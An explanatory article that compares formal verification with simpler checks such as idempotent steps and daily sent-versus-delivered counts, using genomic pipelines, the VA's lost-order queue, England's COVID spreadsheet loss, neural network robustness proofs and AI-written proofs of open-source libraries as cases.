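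Design models and trace checking are of little help in predicting a collapse in performance. If a server slows down, its clients may give up waiting and send their requests again, which slows it further. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulations to study such failures. Genomic pipelines can also exceed the number of requests a server allows. On one day, 118 Trellis analyses failed, and 95% of their logs recorded too many requests to a server.

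### When a workflow engine is enough

The simplest protection is to make each step idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. In the shard example, workers could store each result under the shard's name instead of adding it to a total. If A and B both finished, the second result would replace an identical first one. The study would add up the ten results at the end. This design needs neither lease numbers nor a model.

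Databases can enforce a similar rule. Spark can insert the same rows twice if a failure occurs just after a write (Kunhumveettil, 2022, *JDBC write fails with a PrimaryKeyViolation error*). If the table requires a unique key for each row, the second write causes an error instead of silently duplicating data. *The Genomic Variant Store* (Aster, Balaconis and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 535,662 genomes that skips samples it has already loaded.

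A group can usually do without a design model if all of these conditions hold:

- Each step leaves its input files unchanged and writes to a new directory of its own.
- Other steps can see a result only once it is complete.
- Running a step twice on the same input gives the same result.
- No step updates a shared total or deletes data that another step might need.
- An established workflow engine, not the group's own code, handles retries and lost machines.

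Nextflow encourages most of these habits. In Seqera's documentation, *Cache and resume* warns that Nextflow cannot resume a step that modifies its own input files. The false negative shows that even an established engine can break the first two conditions. Spark's long list of commit bugs is still a good reason to use one, because a small group writing its own coordinator would probably make similar mistakes and have far fewer users to find them.

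Color, a genetic testing company, met most of these conditions apparently without a design model, since its published account mentions none. Mahkovec reports in *Building a high-quality, reliable, and efficient bioinformatics pipeline* that using machines that the provider could reclaim cut computing costs by about 70%, with only occasional duplicated or restarted tasks. Color made its tools give identical output for identical input, and ran each new release on thousands of earlier samples to look for unexplained changes. Its engineers also investigated every failure, because automatic retries can hide a fault that later causes worse problems.

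For most research groups, a design model is not worth the time it takes to learn. They should use an established workflow engine, stop it at random points during a test run, resume it, and compare the output with that of an uninterrupted run. They should also compare the number of samples in the final result with the number enrolled, which would catch an error such as 1,100 samples in a study of 1,000 people. A model is worth a few days' work, or a few weeks' for a beginner, when a group writes its own rules for dividing work among concurrent tasks and a mistake could destroy original data or change a patient's result.

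## Patient records: lost orders and missing test results

Hospital software can lose an order or a test result between one program and the next, whereas a genomic pipeline that loses track of its work can count a sample twice. Lost orders and results are hard to notice because the only sign is that they don't arrive.

### Orders in a queue that nobody watched

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched its medical center in Spokane, Washington, to a new record system made by Cerner, later bought by Oracle. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG), explains how the system lost orders. To request a scan or a follow-up appointment, a doctor chose a location from a menu. Each kind of order worked only with the locations Cerner had matched to it, but the menu also listed others. If the doctor chose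 one of those, the software accepted the order as successful and put it in a list called the unknown queue. The clinic never received the order, and the hospital's staff did not know the list existed.

Four days after the launch, a technician reported lost orders after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the queue had received 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others.

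Reviewers assessed 1,286 orders and identified 149 cases of harm. They rated 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one major case, a psychiatrist asked to see a homeless patient again in four weeks, but nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. The problem continued on a smaller scale. On June 23, 2022, a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centers. In its written reply, VA said the average was for Spokane alone, and that Spokane had 5 orders in the queue that day.

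VA's deputy secretary called the incident a "shared failure of process, not technology" and argued that the radiology orders should not count because those patients were walk-ins. VA OIG answered that radiology staff still had to deal with every order. It also said that VA's old system warned the doctor about an invalid order and blocked anyone from signing it. The second argument is stronger because it means better software had already prevented the same human mistake from causing harm.

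### Test results beyond the last row

In autumn 2020, England's public health agency used Excel files to transfer positive COVID-19 results from laboratories to its own systems, and the process raised no alarm when some results failed to transfer. According to Fetzer and Graeber's *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a spreadsheet reached its row limit and the remaining cases were cut off. Officials gave a slightly different explanation, that some files had grown too large and failed to load.

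Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) counted 15,841 missing cases between September 25 and October 2. All of these patients received their results, but contact tracers did not receive their names and could not warn the people the patients had met. The agency discovered the problem on the night of October 2, sent the missing cases to the tracers within hours, and began splitting large files. It had already ordered a replacement for the old system.

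Fetzer and Graeber compared areas with many late cases to areas with few, and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 deaths. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a Johns Hopkins review, considered the evidence strong but noted that unmeasured differences between the areas could have affected the results. The estimate works out to about eight extra infections per late case, even though three-quarters of the cases were at most a few days late. That is possible if each infection led to several more rounds of transmission, but the true number could be much lower.

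### The rule both systems broke

Both systems violated the same property: every item sent must be either delivered or reported back to its sender. A small design model of VA's order system makes the violation easy to find:

```
sign(order):    allowed if status = draft
                status = sent

route(order):   allowed if status = sent
                if location accepts order:
                    status = delivered
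                else:
                    status = unknown
```

The specification requires every sent order to end up as `delivered` or `returned`. A model checker would find a two-step counterexample in which a doctor signs an order for a location that does not accept it, and the software marks the order `unknown`. No later step applies to an unknown order, so it remains `unknown`. Changing the last line to `status = returned` fixes the design, provided the doctor gets a message.

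VA's old system instead checked the location before allowing a signature. The `else` branch is still needed with this check, because someone might change the location's settings after the doctor signs. VA's later fix had a similar weakness. A program removed bad locations from the menu once a day, so a location that stopped working at noon might have stayed in the menu until the next run. A model that includes settings changes would expose this case. The safest design checks the location first and also returns anything that still fails.

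The model helps only if its author specifies the right property to check. Cerner's designers knew that some orders would not match a location, and they created the queue to catch them. Customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a company forum since 2014. The software fails the check because the specification includes the word "sender", but it would have passed if the designers had written "every order is delivered or placed in a queue".

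Formal verification could also have missed the spreadsheet's size limit. A modeler who treated the spreadsheet as a list of unlimited length would have proved the transfer correct, much as Bentley proved binary search correct for numbers of unlimited size.

### What a daily count would have found

A much cheaper check needs only subtraction:

```
missing = sent - delivered - rejected
```

For example, older Excel files hold at most 65,536 rows. If laboratories send 70,000 rows, the database receives 65,536 and the software rejects none, then 4,464 are missing. The agency can detect this loss without knowing about the row limit.

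The count works only if the numbers come from both ends of the process. The laboratories have to supply the number sent, because anyone who counted the rows in the shortened spreadsheet would get 65,536 on both sides. Similarly, a hospital should count the orders that the radiology department received, because Cerner's software wrongly showed doctors that the lost orders had gone through.

Some orders are always in transit, so the count should include only those older than a set time, such as 24 hours. Otherwise it will almost never be zero, and staff will learn to ignore it. Totals can also match even when an order is lost, if another order is delivered twice. Comparing order numbers instead of totals avoids this problem and identifies the missing orders.

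An engineer might need three days to set this up for one connection, or $3,000 at the $1,000 a day used earlier. VA staff spent roughly 1,050 hours reviewing the lost orders and arranging the missed care, which comes to about $130,000 at the same rate, not counting the harm to patients.

In England, a count on the first night could have revealed the problem about a week earlier. At VA it would have saved only a few days, because staff discovered the queue in the first week. Counting would have helped more over the following months, as orders kept accumulating, because managers would have found it hard to overlook a number that rose every day. Someone would still have had to act on it, though. Cerner sent hospital staff a daily list of the orders in the queue, and inspectors still found hundreds in 2022.

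A daily count is also frequent enough for this kind of harm. The psychiatric appointment was due in four weeks, so finding the lost order a day later would have left plenty of time to schedule the visit. An insulin pump, by contrast, needs a check before each dose.

### Algorithm, configuration or organization

A proof that the code matched its design would have prevented neither incident, because neither came from a faulty algorithm in the usual sense. VA OIG concluded that the unknown queue worked as intended. The menu's configuration sent orders there, and the organizations failed to tell doctors about the queue or to keep it empty. But the software was also designed to accept invalid orders without a warning, so its design contributed to the failure. In England, a file format imposed the limit, and the agency had no check that caught the loss promptly.

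VA's system also lost track of patients who missed appointments in 2022, after its launch in Columbus, Ohio. The software was supposed to add these patients to a queue that prompted staff to reschedule. VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a patient with a history of suicide attempts and drug use who never reached that queue. Staff called twice and sent a letter on the day of the missed appointment, but VA required three calls on separate days. The patient had died of an accidental overdose by the time an employee reported the empty queue, 50 days after the missed appointment.

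Comparing each day's missed appointments with the new entries in the queue would have exposed the fault almost immediately. It is uncertain whether finding it sooner would have saved the patient. VA OIG found that the lack of contact may have contributed to the death, but also that clinicians had not properly assessed the patient's depression.

### VA's system since then

VA stopped almost all new launches of the system in April 2023 to improve it. Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reported that VA had dealt with the unknown queue. The inspector general had recommended that VA evaluate the queue and review why Cerner had not disclosed it. It closed the first recommendation as implemented in February 2023 and the second as not implemented.

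At a U.S. House hearing in February 2025, VA reported hundreds of improvements to its health records system and more than 250 days without an outage. The acting inspector general told the same hearing that problems with missed appointments remained, according to Donovan Smith and Butler in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*. Staff told the reporters that notes still disappeared and that prescriptions sometimes showed the wrong dose. VA itself recorded 4,601 cases of harm linked to the system, 10 of them catastrophic. A VA spokesman said that more than 99% of the cases he had been asked about involved no actual harm, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the department's own classification.

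VA resumed launches of its electronic health record system in April 2026. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November, reports 13 new sites in six months and 26 more planned for 2027. VA officials say the four Michigan hospitals are generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users is unfinished. VA has not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. In May, the VA secretary acknowledged continuing problems at the first hospitals (Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026)).

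The Michigan launch alone involved switching 449 interfaces over, according to VA's *The RoundUP*. Items can disappear at any of them. Modeling them all would be a large project, but one program could run the same count on most of them.

### Integrity and accuracy

Data has integrity if it is not lost or altered between entry and use. It is clinically accurate if the entry was right about the patient, so software that preserves data perfectly can still give a doctor false information.

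VA's medication records have had errors that can't be found by counting orders. Case (2024), testifying for the inspector general, told Congress that changes to a patient's medication list often did not appear at the next appointment. Shane (2024), in *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system*, reported that the records of nearly 250,000 patients might contain mistakes. A doctor in Columbus told Donovan Smith and Butler that she had renewed a morphine prescription and later found twice the dose she had entered.

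| Failure | Type | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| An order goes to the unknown queue | Integrity: lost | Count orders at both ends |
| A missed appointment never reaches the rescheduling queue | Integrity: lost | Compare appointments with queue entries |
| A medication list omits the latest change | Integrity: lost or out of date | Compare the list with the log of changes |
| The system records twice the dose entered | Integrity: altered | Compare the stored dose with the doctor's entry |
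| A doctor enters the wrong dose | Accuracy | Dose limits and a pharmacist's review |
| A nurse records an allergy for the wrong patient | Accuracy | Confirm the patient's identity |

The last two rows are invented examples. A proof could cover the first four rows if someone wrote the right specification. In the last two, even verified software would preserve the mistake. A dose limit would catch an impossible dose but not a plausible one meant for another patient.

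### Where proof does suit patient data

Storage is a better candidate for proof than a whole record system because its specification is exact and rarely changes. Suppose saving a new allergy changes three disk blocks: the patient's record, an index and the list of free space. If the power fails after the first change, the index no longer matches the record.

FSCQ, a file system that researchers at MIT presented in 2015, prevents this with a log. It writes all three changes to the log, adds a mark to show that the set is complete, and then copies the changes to their proper places. After a crash, FSCQ copies all three changes again if the mark is there and ignores them if it isn't. The patient's file therefore contains the whole update or none of it. The power may also fail during recovery, so repeating the copying must do no harm.

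The researchers proved this in Coq. Each operation has a precondition, a postcondition and a crash condition, which describes every state the disk could be in if the power failed partway through. The code and proofs total roughly 30,000 lines. The proof assumes that the disk writes each block completely and later returns what it stored.

In 2018, another group tested file systems by simulating crashes and found ten new bugs in widely used Linux file systems and one in FSCQ that could lose data. The FSCQ bug was in unverified code that connected the file system to the operating system, the same kind of place where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. FSCQ has remained a research system. It would not have helped the patients in Spokane either, because protecting data from crashes doesn't stop an order from going to the wrong queue.

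Access control has had more practical success. Cedar, a language from Amazon, lets an organization write its access rules separately from the rest of its software. A hospital might write:

```
permit (principal in Role::"WardNurse",
        action == Action::"read",
        resource in Ward::"7");

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.restricted };
```

The first rule lets ward nurses read the records in ward 7, and the second blocks access to restricted records. Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved that it denies any request that no rule permits, and that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. Customers use faster Rust code, which the developers did not prove correct. They test it by running the code and the model on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the answers, a check that GlucOS lacked. The developers reported in 2024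 that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and the testing another 21. Amazon uses Cedar in a commercial service that makes access decisions for other companies' software.

These proofs don't show that a hospital's rules are sensible. The `forbid` rule above would also lock out a doctor in an emergency, and Cedar would enforce it correctly. But Cedar's rules are simple enough for an SMT solver to compare two versions and find a request that only one allows. A hospital could use this to check that a new rule does not open restricted records to more people.

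There is little evidence of verified software in health care itself, but hospitals use some verified code indirectly. Firefox, for example, includes verified cryptographic code from HACL*, so a doctor who opens a patient record in Firefox may rely on it.

A hospital should check every day that each program received what the previous one sent, and assign a named person to resolve any differences, rather than pay to verify its record system. A design model is easier to justify for a company like Oracle, because a few days spent modeling the routing rules could protect patients at every hospital that uses those rules. Verified storage and access control are worth choosing when they are available ready-made, but they would not have prevented either of these incidents.

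## Neural networks in medicine: what can be proved about a learned model

An engineer can write an exact rule for delivering a scan order, because the order either reaches the radiology department or doesn't. Nobody has a similar rule for what a neural network should find in the scan. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples instead of from a programmer. Researchers can still prove some things about a trained network, most often that small changes to the input don't change its answer.

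### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a set distance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give a formal definition. For an input `x` and a distance `d`, it amounts to:

```
for every y:  if distance(x, y) <= d,  then answer(y) = answer(x)
```

Distance here usually means the largest change to any single input value. Pixel brightness is often stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a distance of 2/255 allows each value to rise or fall by up to two steps. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Even counting only whole steps, more than 10^2000 images lie within that distance, too many to test one by one.

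### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to cover every input at once is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network reads two measurements of a heartbeat, `x1` and `x2`, and flags the heartbeat as abnormal if its score is above 0:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
score = h1 - h2 - 1
```

The two middle values form the hidden layer. The `max` operation, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. For a heartbeat with `x1` = 3 and `x2` = 1, the hidden values are 4 and 2 and the score is 1, so the network flags it. The table shows the ranges when each measurement may be off by 0.1 or 0.3.

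| | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| `x1` | 2.9 to 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| `x2` | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| `h1` | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| `h2` | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Calculated score | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| True score | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Result | **Certified** | **Not certified** |

At a distance of 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3.8 − 2.2 − 1 = 0.6. Because this is above 0, the calculation proves that the network flags every heartbeat in the range.

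At 0.3, the calculated range reaches −0.2, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The value −0.2 combines the lowest `h1`, which occurs only when `x1` is 2.7, with the highest `h2`, which occurs only when `x1` is 3.3, and no heartbeat can have both. Both hidden values stay positive here, so the score is (`x1` + `x2`) − (`x1` − `x2`) − 1, which simplifies to 2 × `x2` − 1 and never falls below 0.4.

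Splitting the range fixes this. If `x1` lies between 2.7 and 3.0, `h1` is at least 3.4 and `h2` at most 2.3, so the score is at least 0.1. If `x1` lies between 3.0 and 3.3, `h1` is at least 3.7 and `h2` at most 2.6, so the score is again at least 0.1. The two halves cover every case, which proves the network robust at 0.3.

This is a small example of reachability analysis, which researchers also used to bound a patient's glucose. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review, notes that some tools calculate the exact set of outputs, while others calculate a larger set guaranteed to contain it. The larger set is quicker to find but can cause false alarms like the one above. Bounds also tend to loosen with every layer, and a large network may need a huge number of splits.

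### How far verifiers reach

The best-known early test of neural network verification was on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked such properties with a solver called Reluplex. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

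Those networks are now easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in July 2026, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The competition also grew to 24 regular sets of problems, from 16 a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

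The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, keeps its bounds as formulas instead of plain ranges, so terms like `x1` can cancel, and it splits the problem when the bounds are still too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
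| Filters for chatbot questions, some of them medical | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | Not reported | 38 of 60 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 problems changed only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply values together in ways that are hard to bound. Those in the competition had only two or three layers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs checking, because the people who set the problems had removed those with known counterexamples, so incorrect claims of proof might have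 gone unnoticed.

The 94% doesn't predict how well a verifier would do on a hospital's network. Teams proposed and voted on the problems, and they often removed easy ones or chose hard ones on purpose. None of the regular sets used medical images.

The chatbot filters come closest to medicine because they are meant to recognize requests for medical advice, among other questions, however a user words them. The researchers rephrased each sentence many times, turned every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The filter had to classify every point in the box correctly. It failed in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box need not match any sentence that a person could write.

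### Two studies on medical data

In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) tried to make medical networks easier to verify. They trained a separate small network for each of 23 patients with epilepsy, to detect seizures from scalp electrodes, and for each of 14 people with irregular heartbeats. The seizure detectors took 2,048 readings and had two filtering layers followed by a layer of 40 neurons.

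The researchers then set as many weights as possible to zero, one layer at a time, because the bounds loosen less when there are fewer connections. At each step, they required the network's answers on a separate set of recordings to stay the same. This let verifiers prove robustness for up to 24 times as many seizure samples and up to 34 times as many heartbeat samples, while predictive performance stayed similar.

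Those ratios are less impressive than they sound because the verifier originally certified so few samples, at most about 4% where the gain was 24-fold and at most 3% where it was 34-fold. The test sets were also small, averaging about 50 samples per epilepsy patient. The study is still useful because it shows that a team can design a network with verification in mind, as the hospital engineers did with the neutron therapy software when they banned complicated features.

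Larger networks need a different method. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applies randomized smoothing to networks that outline organs or lesions. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer for each pixel. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can overturn it. The paper also uses a second network to remove noise before the outlining step.

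In tests on five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies, the certified outlines still overlapped well with the correct ones when the images were heavily altered. The method doesn't depend on the network's inner structure, so it can handle networks that are too large for methods that compute bounds. However, the guarantee is statistical, because it relies on a sample of noisy copies of each image, and it applies to the majority vote across those copies, not to the original network. Running the network many times also makes each image slower to process.

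Failing to certify a network does not show that it is fragile. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) tries to certify networks' explanations, meaning the parts of an image that most influenced each answer. Deliberate attacks rarely changed the explanations of an ordinary network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, but the method could not certify them. It produced useful certificates only for networks trained for the purpose.

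### Why robustness is not diagnostic accuracy

Robustness depends on whether a network's outputs agree with one another, not on whether they match the patient's condition. A network that labels every scan "healthy" is therefore perfectly robust at any distance, even though it misses every tumor.

Le and Cao trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers used in training. All ten had an accuracy of about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of 100 test images that the verifier could certify averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. A hospital that chose a network by its accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing about its robustness.

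Choosing the most robust of the ten might not help either. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of frost on Mars and compared each network's results on two halves of the test set. The correlation between the halves was as low as 0.31, so a network that did well on one half often did no better than the others on the second. The experiment covered only ten networks of one design per dataset, but the differences were large enough to matter.

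Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy. In the competition's set of robustly trained networks, one design classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly when trained for a distance of 2/255, and the verifier certified 66.0% as both correct and robust. When trained for 8/255, the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%. A clinic would rarely accept that loss of accuracy for protection against changes that may never occur.

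Choosing the distance is also a medical decision. If the distance is too small, the certificate doesn't cover a scan from another manufacturer's machine, which may differ in every pixel. If it is too large, the range around a healthy scan may include scans with a faint early tumor. A proof of robustness would then show that the network misses that tumor.

### Why "detects the tumor" has no formal specification

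To prove that a network detects tumors, someone would first have to complete this postcondition:

```
answer = "tumor"  if and only if  ______
```

Proving that a network detects tumors correctly requires a formula over pixel values that is true for scans of patients with a tumor and false for all others. Nobody has such a formula, which is why developers train a network instead of running the formula directly. The formula may not even exist, because two patients can have nearly identical scans when only one of them has a tumor.

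A list of scans with confirmed diagnoses can't serve as the specification either. It gives the correct diagnosis only for the patients on the list, so checking a network against it is testing rather than formal verification.

Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because the network's inputs are physical quantities. They can express "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on an angle, a distance and two speeds. Some medical networks also have inputs like these. For example, a hospital could require that the predicted risk of kidney failure never fall when the level of creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys leave in the blood, rises and nothing else changes. Verifiers can check rules of this kind. The competition included one for networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and the winner settled all 62 problems in that set. A network that passes such a check can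 still predict badly, but a failure would reveal a real fault.

### Proofs about the code

All these results concern a trained model with fixed weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the check has to be repeated. A proof about machine-learning code instead covers the program that trains or runs models, whatever their weights.

Bugs in training code are hard to notice. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. If the code calculates some gradients wrongly, training usually still runs, but the network learns less well than it should, and a developer may blame the data.

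In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill presented Certigrad, an early attempt to rule out such bugs. They wrote a training system in Lean and proved that the gradients it calculates are correct on average, as this kind of training requires. The system trained a network about as efficiently as TensorFlow, a standard tool. The proof used exact real numbers, while the running program rounded them and relied on an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. The proof also could not show that a network trained this way would perform its task well.

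A bug in a verifier can produce a false certificate, so more recent work has applied proof to the verifiers themselves. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code has been proved correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically checks whether the mathematical rules behind a certifier are valid.

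The competition shows why this is needed. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although an AI model wrote most of its code in two months. Organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they built the problem with a known answer.

Rounding can also make a verifier's result wrong, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. Le and Cao cite a set of problems designed to expose such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' results were wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check. That would reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted, and a manufacturer that wants to submit a certificate to a regulator should look for a tool that already produces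 such proofs.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to prove much more than robustness. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI systems show that the systems' effects on the world will be acceptable. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and they would put the burden of proof on the developer above some level of risk.

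The attempt to prove that an insulin controller keeps glucose in range had the same three parts, and its weak point was the patient model.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that this problem is general. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving proofs. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. For a patient, those conditions would include the state of every organ that affects the result.

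In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who helps develop a widely used property-based testing tool, welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He says some proposals would need advances in biology comparable to a thousand years of progress, and notes that researchers still cannot explain much of the RNA they find in people.

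In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He thinks the slow adoption of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned and verifying that, because the network itself is opaque. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. He also argues that the most capable AI systems should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs already are.

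Omohundro was right that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, but that doesn't fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology. Tegmark's example worked because addition has an exact specification, which tumor detection lacks. His comparison with drugs also supports the opposite conclusion, because regulators evaluate drugs using clinical trials, not proofs about the body.

Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about patient outcomes, such as "this patient's glucose will stay above 70." It is much weaker against limits on what the software does, such as the insulin app's dose limit, because developers can prove that the software obeys them without a model of the patient.

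### When trials and monitoring are the better spending

A clinical study measures how well a network performs on real patients, which the proofs do not cover. Suppose a network reads scans from 300 patients with confirmed cancer and detects 270 of the cancers. Its detection rate is 90%, with an uncertainty interval from about 87% to 93%. That rate reflects the effects of blurred images, unusual anatomy and differences between scanners, provided the patients resemble those the hospital treats. To measure false alarms, a study must also include patients without cancer. The studies of AI device recalls also suggest, though not conclusively, that clinical validation matters.

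A study can still go out of date when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. The hospital should keep comparing the network's answers with later biopsies and diagnoses. It should also watch for sudden changes in the share of scans the network flags, which appear much sooner than those results. A robustness certificate would not reveal a change in scanner or patients, because it covers only small differences from scans that someone has already checked.

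Verifying a diagnostic network is worth doing only after a clinical study and a monitoring plan are in place. A robustness check is then reasonable if the network is small and sensor noise is a realistic threat, as it may be for a wearable seizure detector. Verifying the network itself should have higher priority when it has a few physical inputs and an expert can state an exact rule for its output.

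## Proofs written by AI: 123 libraries in October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that verification is now practical for ordinary projects. The work took a few weeks, whereas the main seL4 proof took 20.5 person-years. But most of the new proofs establish much weaker properties than the seL4 proof does.

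### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for failures. Programmers had already written small test programs for these libraries, each of which passes the input to one part of the code. Here is an invented example for a library that reads DNA sequence files:

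```
fuzz_test(data):
    record = parse(data)
    average_quality(record)

average_quality(record):
    total = 0
    for i from 0 to length(record.letters) - 1:
        total = total + record.qualities[i]
    return total / length(record.letters)
```

A sequencing machine gives each letter a quality score, so a normal record has as many scores as letters. If a damaged record has ten letters but nine scores, the loop reads past the end of the list of scores. A fuzzer finds this bug only if it generates a mismatched record that `parse` accepts.

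The team turned each test into a theorem of roughly this form:

```
for every data with size(data) < 64 MB:
    the program that runs fuzz_test(data) exits normally
```

A program that exits normally has not crashed, misused memory or failed an assertion (a check that stops the program when a stated condition is false). The number of inputs the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a test program enters a library.

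The theorems are about compiled programs, not source code. The team compiled each test for RISC-V, an open processor design, and used a formal model of the processor and of how Linux responds to the program. The proof covers the instructions the compiler produced, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that this approach also lets a team verify existing software without rewriting it in a language designed for proof.

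### Proving and patching

To prove the theorem for the DNA example, Claude would need to show that `i` is within the list of scores every time the loop reads one. The loop guarantees only that `i` is within the list of letters. If `parse` rejects records with unequal lists, Claude can prove that first and then finish the proof. If it doesn't, the theorem is false, and the step Claude cannot prove leads it to an input that breaks the program. Claude can then add the missing check to `parse` and return to the proof.

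The proof assistant Rocq checks Claude's proofs, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML, a format in which hospitals exchange many documents. Certain inputs made libexpat overflow a buffer, going past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Anthropic says some of the hundreds of bugs had gone undetected for years.

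Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still running the old version has the bug and no proof. Anthropic has invited others to check its results. The material it is publishing includes the proofs that needed no code changes and the specifications Claude could not prove.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET give the same total length, about 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. OpenNET also reports that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read proofs of that length, but this isn't necessary if the checker is correct and the theorems state the intended properties.

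The "few weeks" are elapsed time, so they are not directly comparable with seL4's person-years. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's announcement. If all of them had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent a little over one person-year, plus the computing and any tools they had built beforehand. That is still very little effort for 239 theorems about real software.

### What the theorems leave out

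The theorems cover only RISC-V processors. In the DNA example, the last line divides by zero if a record has no letters. On RISC-V, dividing a whole number by zero returns a fixed value and the program continues, so the theorem would hold. On the x86 processors in most hospital computers, the same division normally stops the program.

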